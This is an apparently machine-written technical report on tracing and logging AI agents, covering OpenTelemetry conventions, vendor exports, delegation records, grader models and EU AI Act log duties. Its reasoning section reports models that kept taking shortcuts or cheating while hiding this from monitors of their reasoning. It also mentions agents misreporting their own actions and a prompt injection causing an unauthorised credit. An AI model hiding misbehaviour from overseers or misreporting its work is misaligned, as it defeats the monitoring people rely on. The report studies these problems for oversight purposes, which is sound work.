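In May 2026, Greptime listed Anthropic's models among those for which developers depended on community libraries. On 14 October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in which the company exports traces itself. The beta covers Anthropic's programming libraries, Managed Agents (which run on Anthropic's servers) and the Messages API (through which applications call Claude models). The libraries export traces automatically. For Managed Agents and the Messages API, a customer enters a destination in the Claude Console. Anthropic then sends that destination traces that record each agent turn, model call and tool use, with its duration, token counts and identifiers.

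Anthropic says these traces follow the GenAI conventions, and Honeycomb, which receives them, confirms this in *Instrumenting AI Agents*. Anthropic's announcement lists twelve products that can receive the traces, including Datadog, Langfuse and Arize, and says any other tool with a standard OTLP endpoint will also work. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reported another destination on 4 November. The export also gives Managed Agents customers traces they could hardly collect themselves, because the agent's loop runs on Anthropic's servers and not in the customer's code.

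Claude Code follows the common format less closely. Its trace spans have names such as `claude_code.llm_request`, and Anthropic's reference lists the older `gen_ai.system` as the provider attribute. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's tracing is still in beta and stays off until the user sets three environment variables.

Claude Code's `input_tokens` leaves out cached tokens, which the conventions include, so renaming the attribute isn't enough. If Claude Code had made the second model call in the invoice trace, with 910 of the 1,160 tokens coming from the cache, it would have reported 250 under `input_tokens` and 910 under `cache_read_tokens`. A collector rule that only renamed the first attribute would produce a valid `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` of 250, less than a quarter of the correct 1,160. Honeycomb's rule adds the counts together, but if one of the cache counts is missing, it uses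 `input_tokens` alone.

Honeycomb's rules also rename `claude_code.tool` to `execute_tool`, which makes two details easy to misread. The original span includes the time Claude Code spends waiting for the user's permission, so a command that runs for 0.3 seconds after a 40-second wait would look like a 40.3-second tool call. Claude Code also marks failures only on a child span, `claude_code.tool.execution`, so an engineer who searches the `execute_tool` spans for errors would find none, even if commands had failed. The child spans show both the wait and the failures.

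Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, runs Claude Code in the background and produces the same spans. Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change between releases. It also says that export errors are hidden by default, so if the collector's address is wrong, the agent works normally but its telemetry is lost. A developer can turn on diagnostics to see these errors.

Anthropic's products also differ in how they handle text. Claude Code and the Agent SDK leave prompts and tool content out of their telemetry unless the user asks for them. Anthropic says that traces from Claude's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook include prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses once a customer sets up a collector. A company that has approved Claude Code's telemetry therefore has reason to review the add-ins separately for customer data. Anthropic's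 *Monitoring* describes Cowork, the company's agent for office work, as exporting separate events over the protocol for logs.

OpenAI started with its own format. When its Agents SDK came out in 2025, it traced every run by default and sent the traces to OpenAI's dashboard. The traces included the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls unless the developer excluded them. Developers could add a processor to send the data elsewhere, and many observability vendors supplied one. OpenTelemetry's instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library offers standard names, and Greptime calls it the most mature GenAI instrumentation.

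OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained an OpenTelemetry export later in 2025. The export was off by default and used event names beginning with `codex.`. As of July 2026, Langfuse connects to Codex through a plugin that runs after each turn instead of through this export. It also lists a similar script for Claude Code and a direct OpenTelemetry export for GitHub Copilot. Scripts like these let Langfuse choose the names itself, but it has to maintain a separate script for each agent.

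In 2025, spans from Google's agent framework, the Agent Development Kit, mixed `gen_ai.*` attributes with Google's own `gcp.vertex.agent.*` attributes, which held the full text of model requests and responses by default. Tessl reports that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, sends traces, metrics and logs under `gen_ai.*` names. That report is worth checking against real output, because Tessl's notes contradict Anthropic's documentation on one of Claude Code's defaults. Gemini CLI's telemetry was off by default in 2025, but turning it on recorded prompts unless the user set `logPrompts` to false. Codex and Claude Code require a second setting before they record prompts.

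### Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud platforms

A cloud platform runs agents customers built with many different frameworks, so the names in its traces depend mostly on the framework. Groves gives top grades to Amazon's Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework. He calls Strands "pretty close to perfect" and says a vendor that receives its data has cross-checked the output. He considers Microsoft Agent Framework possibly the cleanest framework from any large vendor, partly because its .NET code specifies exactly which version of the conventions it follows. He didn't grade Google's Agent Development Kit.

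The platforms differ more in where they first send traces than in the format they use. Microsoft Foundry stores traces in Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. In 2025, Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, sent them to Amazon CloudWatch, and Google Cloud's agent service used Cloud Trace. Each destination is the vendor's own product, which is convenient for a company that uses one cloud. A company that runs agents on two clouds has to configure an exporter or a collector to see all its traces in one place.

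Amazon Bedrock can also log the full text of every model request and response. In 2025 this feature was off by default, and it produces separate log entries rather than a tree of spans. An investigator could find the outdated invoice in these entries, but would have to match it to the right agent run.

Running a model through a cloud platform can also break the link between traces. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it sends its trace identifier with each model request and records a link to the trace on Anthropic's side. It doesn't send the identifier to other providers, so a company that runs Claude Code through Bedrock loses this link.

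The next table compares the main products. Entries marked 2025 describe the product late that year, and the vendor may have changed it since.

| Product | Native export | Naming scheme | Content captured by default | Export to rival tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Platform | Yes, public beta | GenAI conventions | Announced fields are duration, tokens and IDs | Yes, any OTLP tool |
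| Anthropic: Claude Code | Yes, beta, off by default | `claude_code.*` with some `gen_ai.*` | No | Yes, any OTLP tool |
| OpenAI: Agents SDK (2025) | To OpenAI's dashboard, on by default | OpenAI's own | Yes | Through added processors |
| OpenAI: Codex (2025) | Yes, off by default | `codex.*` | Prompts: no | Yes, over OTLP |
| Google: Gemini CLI | Yes, off by default (2025) | `gen_ai.*`, according to Tessl | Prompts: yes, once telemetry is on (2025) | Yes, over OTLP |
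| Google: Agent Development Kit on Google Cloud (2025) | Yes, to Cloud Trace | `gen_ai.*` and `gcp.vertex.agent.*` | Yes | Yes, with configuration |
| Amazon: Strands on Bedrock AgentCore | Yes, to CloudWatch (2025) | GenAI conventions | Yes (2025) | Yes, with configuration |
| Microsoft: Agent Framework on Foundry | Yes, to Application Insights | GenAI conventions | No | Yes, with configuration |

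All eight products can send data to a rival's tool, so data transport doesn't lock customers in. Dashboards are harder to move, because a query written for `claude_code.llm_request` returns nothing from Agent Framework traces. Differences in captured content matter more for investigations, because two companies could have the same agent failure and use the same observability tool, but only one would have the text needed to investigate it.

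The receiving tool can also require more than the conventions do. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier and an agent name on agent spans, while the conventions require them only under certain conditions. In the example trace, the lookup has no conversation identifier and only the top span has an agent name. The trace follows the conventions, but Honeycomb's agent view would label the model calls and the lookup "Unknown" and couldn't group the lookup with the rest of the conversation.

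### Checking the data with Weaver

Weaver, the checking program that Groves recommends, uses a *registry*, a machine-readable list of the official attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design* describes Weaver's `live-check` command, which compares what an application emits with the registry and produces a compliance report. A company can add its own attributes in a custom registry.

According to *Weaver Live Check*, the program loads the registry, then takes samples from a file, from another program's output or directly over OTLP. It converts the samples into a common internal form, and components called advisors assess each one and produce the findings. Simplified Guide, a how-to site, says the findings cover deprecated, unstable and mismatched fields.

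For the faulty versions of the invoice trace, Weaver should report `llm.token_count.prompt` as unknown, `gen_ai.system` as deprecated and the text value "1160" as the wrong type. It would probably also flag correct attributes as unstable, because the GenAI conventions are still in development. A team therefore has to decide which findings should block a release, or its engineers will soon ignore the report.

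Weaver wouldn't catch Claude Code's uncorrected count of 250 tokens. The name is official and the value is a whole number, so nothing in the registry rules it out. An engineer can find such errors by making one model call with a known prompt and comparing the trace with the token usage the provider reports.

A company should also check the data after the last conversion it controls, because a collector can rename spans that were correct when the application sent them. Simplified Guide recommends repeating the check after collector changes and library upgrades. Sessionize's *Telemetry that matches your model, verified live*, the summary of a conference talk on Weaver, suggests building the check into the automated tests that run before each release. The observability tool may still convert the data on arrival, so Groves advises checking with the vendor as well.

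OpenTelemetry is also using Weaver to produce instrumentation faster. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026), published on 12 November, describes a trial in which AI agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the instrumentation and run Weaver on it. Engineers review both the plan and the code. Weaver should catch the outdated names that Groves warned about in AI-written instrumentation.

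As of December 2026, there appears to be no official conformance mark for GenAI telemetry, and a compliance report from Weaver is not a certificate. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation does run a certification programme for Kubernetes, its software for managing applications across many servers. Vendors submit test results and may then call their product certified.

The difference probably exists because the GenAI conventions have no stable release and require very little. A mark would have to refer to a particular version, which could soon be out of date, and the record of a model call can conform without token counts or text. A useful mark would need a stricter profile that required, for example, that every tool call have its own span and that token counts be numbers. Until one exists, a customer can ask a vendor for a raw sample trace, the version of the conventions it follows and the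 trace's Weaver report.

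## What traces leave out

A trace can pass every check in Weaver and still be little help after a failure. An investigator wants to know which step introduced the error, who authorised the action, why the model chose it and whether the result was any good. The GenAI conventions have optional fields for some of this information, but many traces don't include it.

### Where the error began

In the invoice trace, the wrong amount reaches the customer in the last span, but the error began with the lookup. Errors often appear even further from their source when several agents work together. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) lists missed constraints, weak handoffs and tool errors among the early problems that can go unseen until the final output.

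Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much of a trace someone needs to find the origin of a failure in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They generated 312 synthetic traces of agents that update a ticket, a document or an order, and planted a fault in 216 of them. Suppose an agent should update order A, but an early step picks a valid label that belongs to order B. That choice is the origin of the failure, but nothing looks wrong for several steps. Then a later step looks up the label, the update tool changes order B without an error, and a final check finds the mismatch.

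Five language models checked each trace for a fault and tried to identify the step that introduced it. With the full trace, they identified the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to fields that map generically to OpenTelemetry. The models still detected failures with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of at least 99.5%, but they identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases, they picked the step that updated the wrong record, where the damage first shows.

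In further tests, Zhu and Pu removed only the agent's decision (the label it had picked), and every model's accuracy fell to zero. When they removed the list showing which record each label stood for, accuracy fell to between 9% and 66%. Removing the tools' inputs and outputs did much less harm, and four of the five models did as well or better without them. So a company can store a lot of text and still lack the field needed to explain a failure.

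A stronger model can't make up for a missing decision. The faulty traces come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began, and without the decision the two traces in a pair are identical. Any model that gives the same answer to both will be wrong about at least one. The sensible reply is that the evidence is insufficient, and Zhu and Pu tested whether the models would give it. The last two columns show how often each model named a single origin for traces that could not support one:

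| Model | Found the faulty step in the full trace | Unsupported answers, told to abstain if unsure | Unsupported answers, also told to rule out other origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

With the stricter instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer 34.0% of the cases that did have enough evidence, up from 24.3%. Companies that use a model to read their traces should therefore test it on some failures that the traces can't explain.

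The 0.5% figure applies to traces without content, which Claude Code and Microsoft Agent Framework produce by default, and not to everything OpenTelemetry can record. Zhu and Pu used one conservative set of fields for both their OpenTelemetry and OpenInference views, and that set leaves out content that both schemes allow users to record. A trace that includes message text and tool arguments would often contain the agent's decision. Even then, a choice that the application's own code makes, such as which copy of an invoice to fetch from a cache, appears only if a developer records it.

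Real failures are also harder to trace than planted ones. Zhu and Pu gave the same models 218 traces from TraceElephant, a public collection of failed agent runs. The models picked the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the text included, and in none with the text removed. The range may be a little low, because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long requests, which could have removed some evidence.

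Another way to study the path from cause to symptom is to introduce a fault on purpose and compare the new trace with a normal one. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that does this. When they delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, runs took 48.1 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 13.9 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the average. ChatDev can also take a different route each time it does the same task, so some of the extra time may be due to chance. An engineer who tries this needs many runs, because comparing one normal trace with one faulty trace could be misleading.

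If the billing company's lookup span had recorded the invoice's version and date, and whether the copy came from a cache, an engineer could have found the mistake without the company storing the whole conversation.

### Who authorised the action

Suppose the billing agent can also issue credits. A support manager asks it to correct disputed invoices, with credits of up to €100. At the same time, an auditor asks it to review the same accounts without changing anything. Both have *delegated* authority to the agent, meaning they let it act for them within limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which sets those limits, from identity, which establishes who is acting for whom.

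Suppose an agent does one job for a manager and another for an auditor, using the same account for both. The log later shows that it read a customer's invoice and contract and issued a €70 credit. The log entries would be the same whether the agent issued the credit for the manager, as instructed, or for the auditor, which would have exceeded its authority.

The trace identifier doesn't reliably show which job an action belongs to. The manager's job could produce several traces if a step fails and the agent tries again an hour later, and one trace could include both jobs if the agent handles them as a batch. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that if no field in the telemetry depends on the delegation, the same telemetry fits more than one assignment of actions to delegations. The paper's example doesn't work, though the proof doesn't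 depend on it. The example picks a delegation's events from a set of six, first by trace and then by tool, but all the Drive events are in the same trace, so both methods pick the same three events. Moving one Drive event to the other trace fixes the example.

Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells observability tools. They propose a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every call. OpenTelemetry can carry such an identifier but doesn't define one. They add that a company also needs rules about who may issue the identifier, a link from each delegation to the one it came from, and a way to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose record is missing. Their system doesn't check whether an action was intended. If a prompt injection causes the agent to issue a credit during the manager's job, the record will still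 list the credit under the manager's delegation.

Records get more complicated when agents delegate to other agents. If the billing agent passes the credit to a payments agent, an investigator needs the chain from the manager to the billing agent to the payments agent. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, say that authority must not grow with each delegation. The payments agent could receive permission for credits of up to €70, or €100, but not €500. They propose an architecture but report no performance results.

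*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example of a recorded chain from an agent that investigates database failures at Oracle. The record includes the automatic incident trigger, the payments reliability team, the agent's version and its permission to read the monitoring data for payments.

Most proposals build on OAuth, the standard that allows an app to read someone's calendar without learning the password. The user approves the request, and a server issues a token that states what the app may do and for how long. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents, and a coding agent that hands a task to a ticketing agent would need several nested tokens. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two outcomes when companies use OAuth for agents without changing it. The agent either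 reuses the user's own token, so the log shows the user acting, or gets a permanent key with broad access. Newer "on behalf of" methods avoid the impersonation by exchanging the user's token for another one.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to handle delegation, make agents' logs tamper-proof and tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation. It also lists existing standards that NIST might apply, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

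NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from 27 August, draws on those responses. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for passing authorisation details along a chain of people and agents while narrowing the permissions at each step. It warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who get constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A logged approval therefore may not mean that anyone read the request.

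On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) continued the blog series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project is at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to say "AI"). NCCoE has not yet published the practice guide that the project is meant to produce.

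The project initially covers agents inside companies, not agents from untrusted outside sources. If a customer has her AI assistant ask about an invoice, the billing company may not be able to tell the assistant from the customer, especially if she has given it her password. NIST says work on authenticators for consumers' agents, including at the FIDO Alliance, is still at an early stage.

Researchers and companies have proposed many other designs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which each agent in the chain signs its own part, so the token that grants permission also serves as the record of who passed it on. Such a chain is hard to dispute later, but every participant has to sign, and a company can't always enforce that when its agents run on different vendors' systems. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*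 (2026) mentions an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that records each transfer of authority. *Provable Authority* (2026), which presents a protocol from ChainIT, also checks that the transaction an agent carries out is the one someone approved.

Vendors are already selling or releasing their own controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. Large organisations have not settled on a single approach. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, PYMNTS, 2026).

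*AI Identity* says that both NIST's project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a blocking gap. That goes further than NIST's concept paper, which only asks how to handle delegation. Still, the lack of a standard format is a real problem for anyone investigating across vendors. Until one exists, the billing company can give each agent its own account and add a delegation identifier of its own to every tool call. It will probably have to translate that identifier when a call reaches another company's agent.

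### What the model reasoned

A full record of authority still doesn't explain why an agent took an action. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which their agent makes identical tool calls to check the same database component. In one run it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the other it has recognised a code in the error message. To judge whether the agent would handle the next incident well, an engineer needs to know which of the two happened.

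Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an application can save that text if it receives it. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging system that looks for a marked reasoning segment in the model's response and stores it as a separate event. If there is no such segment, the system stores no reasoning. A customer can therefore log only the reasoning that the model's developer sends.

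Developers made different choices about this. The table describes their products in late 2025, and some have probably changed since.

| Developer and model | Reasoning that a customer received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted reasoning models | Summaries on request |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | Summaries, with full text for some customers by arrangement |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Summaries on request |
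| xAI, Grok 4 | No readable reasoning |
| DeepSeek, hosted reasoning models | Full text |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Full text, for anyone running the model |

*Open-weight* models are models that people can download and run themselves. Whoever runs one can save every token it writes, including the reasoning. OpenAI withheld the full reasoning of its hosted models but could not withhold that of gpt-oss, which is open-weight. A company that needs complete records for investigations therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model, even if a hosted model gives better answers.

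When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text of the model's reasoning. It also wanted to keep the option of monitoring reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable to users. OpenAI can inspect text that its customers can't, so after an incident a customer may have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model wrote.

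Summaries of a model's reasoning lose detail. Suppose the billing agent's model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, including one sentence that notes an older date on the invoice, and the customer's application receives an 80-token summary. The trace can show a count of 2,000 reasoning tokens and a sensible summary but omit the important sentence about the date.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning may not match what the model did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise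 what a model writes in its reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), found a similar pattern. When the researchers strongly penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Both results show that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself, but neither shows how often the reasoning of released models is misleading. Customers usually can't check whether training had this effect on the model they use, because developers control the training and decide how much to publish about it.

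A company could instead ask the agent to fill in a form at each step. Vispute and Kadam have their agent record what it intended, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. Because the fields are fixed, a team can search thousands of runs and count, for example, how often the agent changed its plan after the first step. But the agent writes these entries itself, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may give a coherent account that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. They compare the entries to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful for audits, but a doctor can be questioned about a note later.

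A better safeguard is to have software outside the agent log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes, in logs the agent can't edit. After each run, a program compares these logs with the agent's own account. This can catch an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when it sent a request for Ashburn. The comparison can't confirm the agent's reasons, but it shows an investigator which parts of the account are false.

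### Whether the answer was good

For the March invoice, a program can compare the agent's answer with the balance in the database, and OpenTelemetry's evaluation event can record the result. Many answers have no single correct value to check against. A good explanation of why a customer's bill went up, for example, could take many forms. For these cases, companies often use a *grader model*, a language model that scores another model's output. The grader receives the question, the answer, scoring instructions, and perhaps the documents the agent retrieved. It returns a number or a label, often with a short explanation.

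Graders are cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, but they make mistakes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that graders tended to favour longer answers and could change their verdict when two answers swapped places. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentage is weak evidence about current graders, but a company can run the same swap test on its own grader.

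Products also disagree about what a score means. *Groundedness* usually refers to whether the documents given to the model support its answer. Suppose the billing agent writes: "Your March invoice is for €480. It covers two phone lines. You can pay by card. Payment is due on 14 April." The invoice supports the first three statements but doesn't mention a due date. The table shows how three tools would have scored this answer under their 2025 definitions (Ragas is an open-source library for evaluating AI applications):

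| Tool and measure | How it works | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, groundedness | A grader rates the whole answer from 1 to 5, and 3 or more passes by default | Perhaps 3, a pass |
| Ragas, faithfulness | A grader splits the answer into claims, and the score is the share that the documents support | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Arize Phoenix, hallucination | A grader labels the whole answer "factual" or "hallucinated" | "Hallucinated" |

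The same answer passes in one tool, fails in another and gets 0.75 in the third. Converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't make them comparable. Microsoft's 3 is the midpoint of its scale, so it would become 0.5. That score rates the whole answer, while Ragas's 0.75 is the share of claims the invoice supports. If the agent added five more correct statements from the invoice, the Ragas score would rise to 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89, although the answer would still contain the invented due date.

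All three tools would probably pass the original wrong answer, because it matched the outdated invoice. A groundedness score can show that a model invented a figure, but not that a lookup returned the wrong document.

The same caution applies when a vendor advertises an average groundedness of 95%. A customer would need to know how the vendor defines groundedness, which model grades the answers, what instructions that model receives, what the pass mark is and what kinds of questions are in the sample. Guardrail scores and published safety tests also depend on how their terms are defined.

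A company that relies on a grader can keep a fixed set of answers that people have already judged. If the grader passes 150 of them and people had rejected 30 of those, one in five of its passes is wrong, at least for answers like these. Rerunning the set whenever the grader's model or instructions change will show whether a drop in the nightly scores came from the agent or the grader. Putting the grader's version in the name of the check also helps, since the evaluation event has no separate field for it.

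## Logs the law requires and how long vendors keep data

Most companies can decide what their traces record and when to delete them. The EU's AI Act removes some of that freedom for *high-risk* AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness.

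A billing assistant that only answers questions about invoices isn't on the high-risk list. If the company also let it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would be high-risk, and the company would have to log its operation automatically and keep the logs for at least six months.

### Recording and keeping logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: capturing situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially, helping its *provider* monitor it after launch, and helping its *deployer* oversee it in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its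 own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log for the three purposes.

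Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Authorities can ask a provider for its logs. Fines for breaching these duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

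The billing company built the agent and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer. The developer of the underlying model is normally neither, so a copy of the prompts on its servers doesn't fulfil the billing company's duty to keep logs.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, postponed all of this. According to European Parliament Research, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

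### Two draft standards for logging

Two draft standards provide the detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they divide the work. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and includes an annex that links its clauses to the Act. The split follows the 1991 Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN avoid duplicating each other's standards.

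ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists the time, the source, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level as the typical parts of a log entry. Three things can trigger an entry: ordinary operation (such as a user's request or a software error), automated monitoring (such as a program detecting an attack) and human oversight (such as an employee stepping in). An annex includes, only as an example, an information model that sets out what data a log can hold and how to structure it.

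Under this draft, a company chooses which events to log, and how often, based on risk. For example, it might log more often during a cyberattack. The company has to justify these choices in the system's technical documentation, along with the precision of its timestamps, its privacy limits and what happens when the log storage is full.

BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a European logging standard, called for machine-readable log formats, possibly with an open-source library, and argued that automation would reduce the cost of assessments for small companies. VDE notes that the later draft imposes no fixed schema, so two companies could both follow ISO/IEC 24970 and still produce logs that an auditor's software can't read without translation. The GenAI conventions could supply common names, though OpenTelemetry didn't design them around the purposes in Article 12.

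The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* of May 2026, gives more detail on how much logging is enough. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider must also assess what kinds of harm could occur. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

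CEN defines "event" broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen. The March invoice fits this well, because the €70 credit should have changed the balance the lookup returned, but the lookup still returned €480.

By late October, the Commission had not cited ISO/IEC 24970 or prEN 18229-1 in the EU's Official Journal, so neither standard carried the legal presumption of conformity that comes with citation. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July. On 21 October, European Parliament Research counted EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard.

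ISO may have published its AI system logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, in the autumn, but the listings don't confirm it. StandICT.eu's undated entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, labels it a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry from German standards body DIN, uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the German version as a project, so the year is weak evidence of publication.

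The European standard will probably take longer. CEN-CENELEC wanted the key AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, but the catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. The draft entered the enquiry more than 15 months late, so it may be published even later unless CEN saves time by skipping the formal vote. The draft also relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and on prEN 18228, a separate draft about risk management.

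The Commission then needs time to review the text. EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would be cited around the end of August, leaving companies with Annex III systems about three months. Most will have to design their logs from the drafts and correct them later.

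### The invoice trace as a legal log

Suppose the billing company offers instalments to customers who owe no more than €450 and pass a credit check. The customer with the March invoice owes €410 and should qualify, but when she asks to pay in instalments, the agent reads €480 from the outdated invoice and refuses. The trace again shows four spans and no errors.

The next table compares the fields in that trace with those a legally required log would need. Article 12 states what the logs are for but doesn't list fields, so the mapping is an interpretation based on the two drafts.

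| Field in the trace | Use in a legal log | What an ordinary trace lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Start time and duration | Shows when events happened and in what order | A documented reason for the precision chosen |
| Span and parent identifiers, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Links related events | The person or department that authorised the action |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Gives the type of event | Corrections and overrides by employees |
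| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` | Identifies the source of an event | The versions of the agent's instructions and of the tool |
| `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Reveals a change of model | Whether the provider had assessed the new model |
| Token counts and finish reasons | Can reveal unusual inputs or cut-off answers | Whether the decision was right |
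| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` and message text | Shows the data behind the decision | All of it, unless the company has opted in |
| Span status | Shows technical errors | Wrong decisions, and how serious they are |

The missing versions matter because an authority must be able to check which system made the decision. If someone changes the limit in the agent's instructions from €450 to €500, the agent will treat customers differently, but every default field in the trace will stay the same. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the agent's version, but it helps only if the company updates the version number whenever it edits the instructions.

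Records of human oversight are also easy to lose. An employee might overturn the agent's refusal in the billing software the next morning, after the agent's trace has ended. The company would have to log that correction separately with the same conversation identifier, or an investigator would see the refusal but not the correction.

Sampling is a bigger problem. At 1,000 runs a day, the agent produces about 182,000 traces in six months. If the collector keeps only 5% of the traces without errors, it keeps about 9,100 of them. Article 12 doesn't require a record of every event, so some sampling may be lawful, but a high-risk agent needs a rule that keeps every credit decision and samples only ordinary questions.

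Some vendors already sell tools that turn traces into compliance evidence. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a product from Algen.AI, where most of them work. It builds on OpenTelemetry and produces evidence packages that they map to several articles of the Act, including 12, 19 and 26(6). It also computes a *hash* of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. This helps detect tampering if the company stores the hash where the person altering the log can't reach it. But a hash can't show what the trace left out, so if the instrumentation never recorded the invoice, an intact evidence package still won't explain the refusal.

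### How long vendors keep prompts and outputs

Vendors usually delete business customers' prompts and outputs within weeks, so a company with gaps in its own logs may not be able to recover the missing text from them. They store this data mainly to detect abuse, such as attempts to write malware, and to run features that need it. The table summarises the vendors' published policies in late 2025, and some have probably changed since. None of the five vendors then trained its models on business customers' data by default.

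| Service | Usual retention | Main purpose | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Abuse monitoring | Files and some stored conversations last until the customer deletes them |
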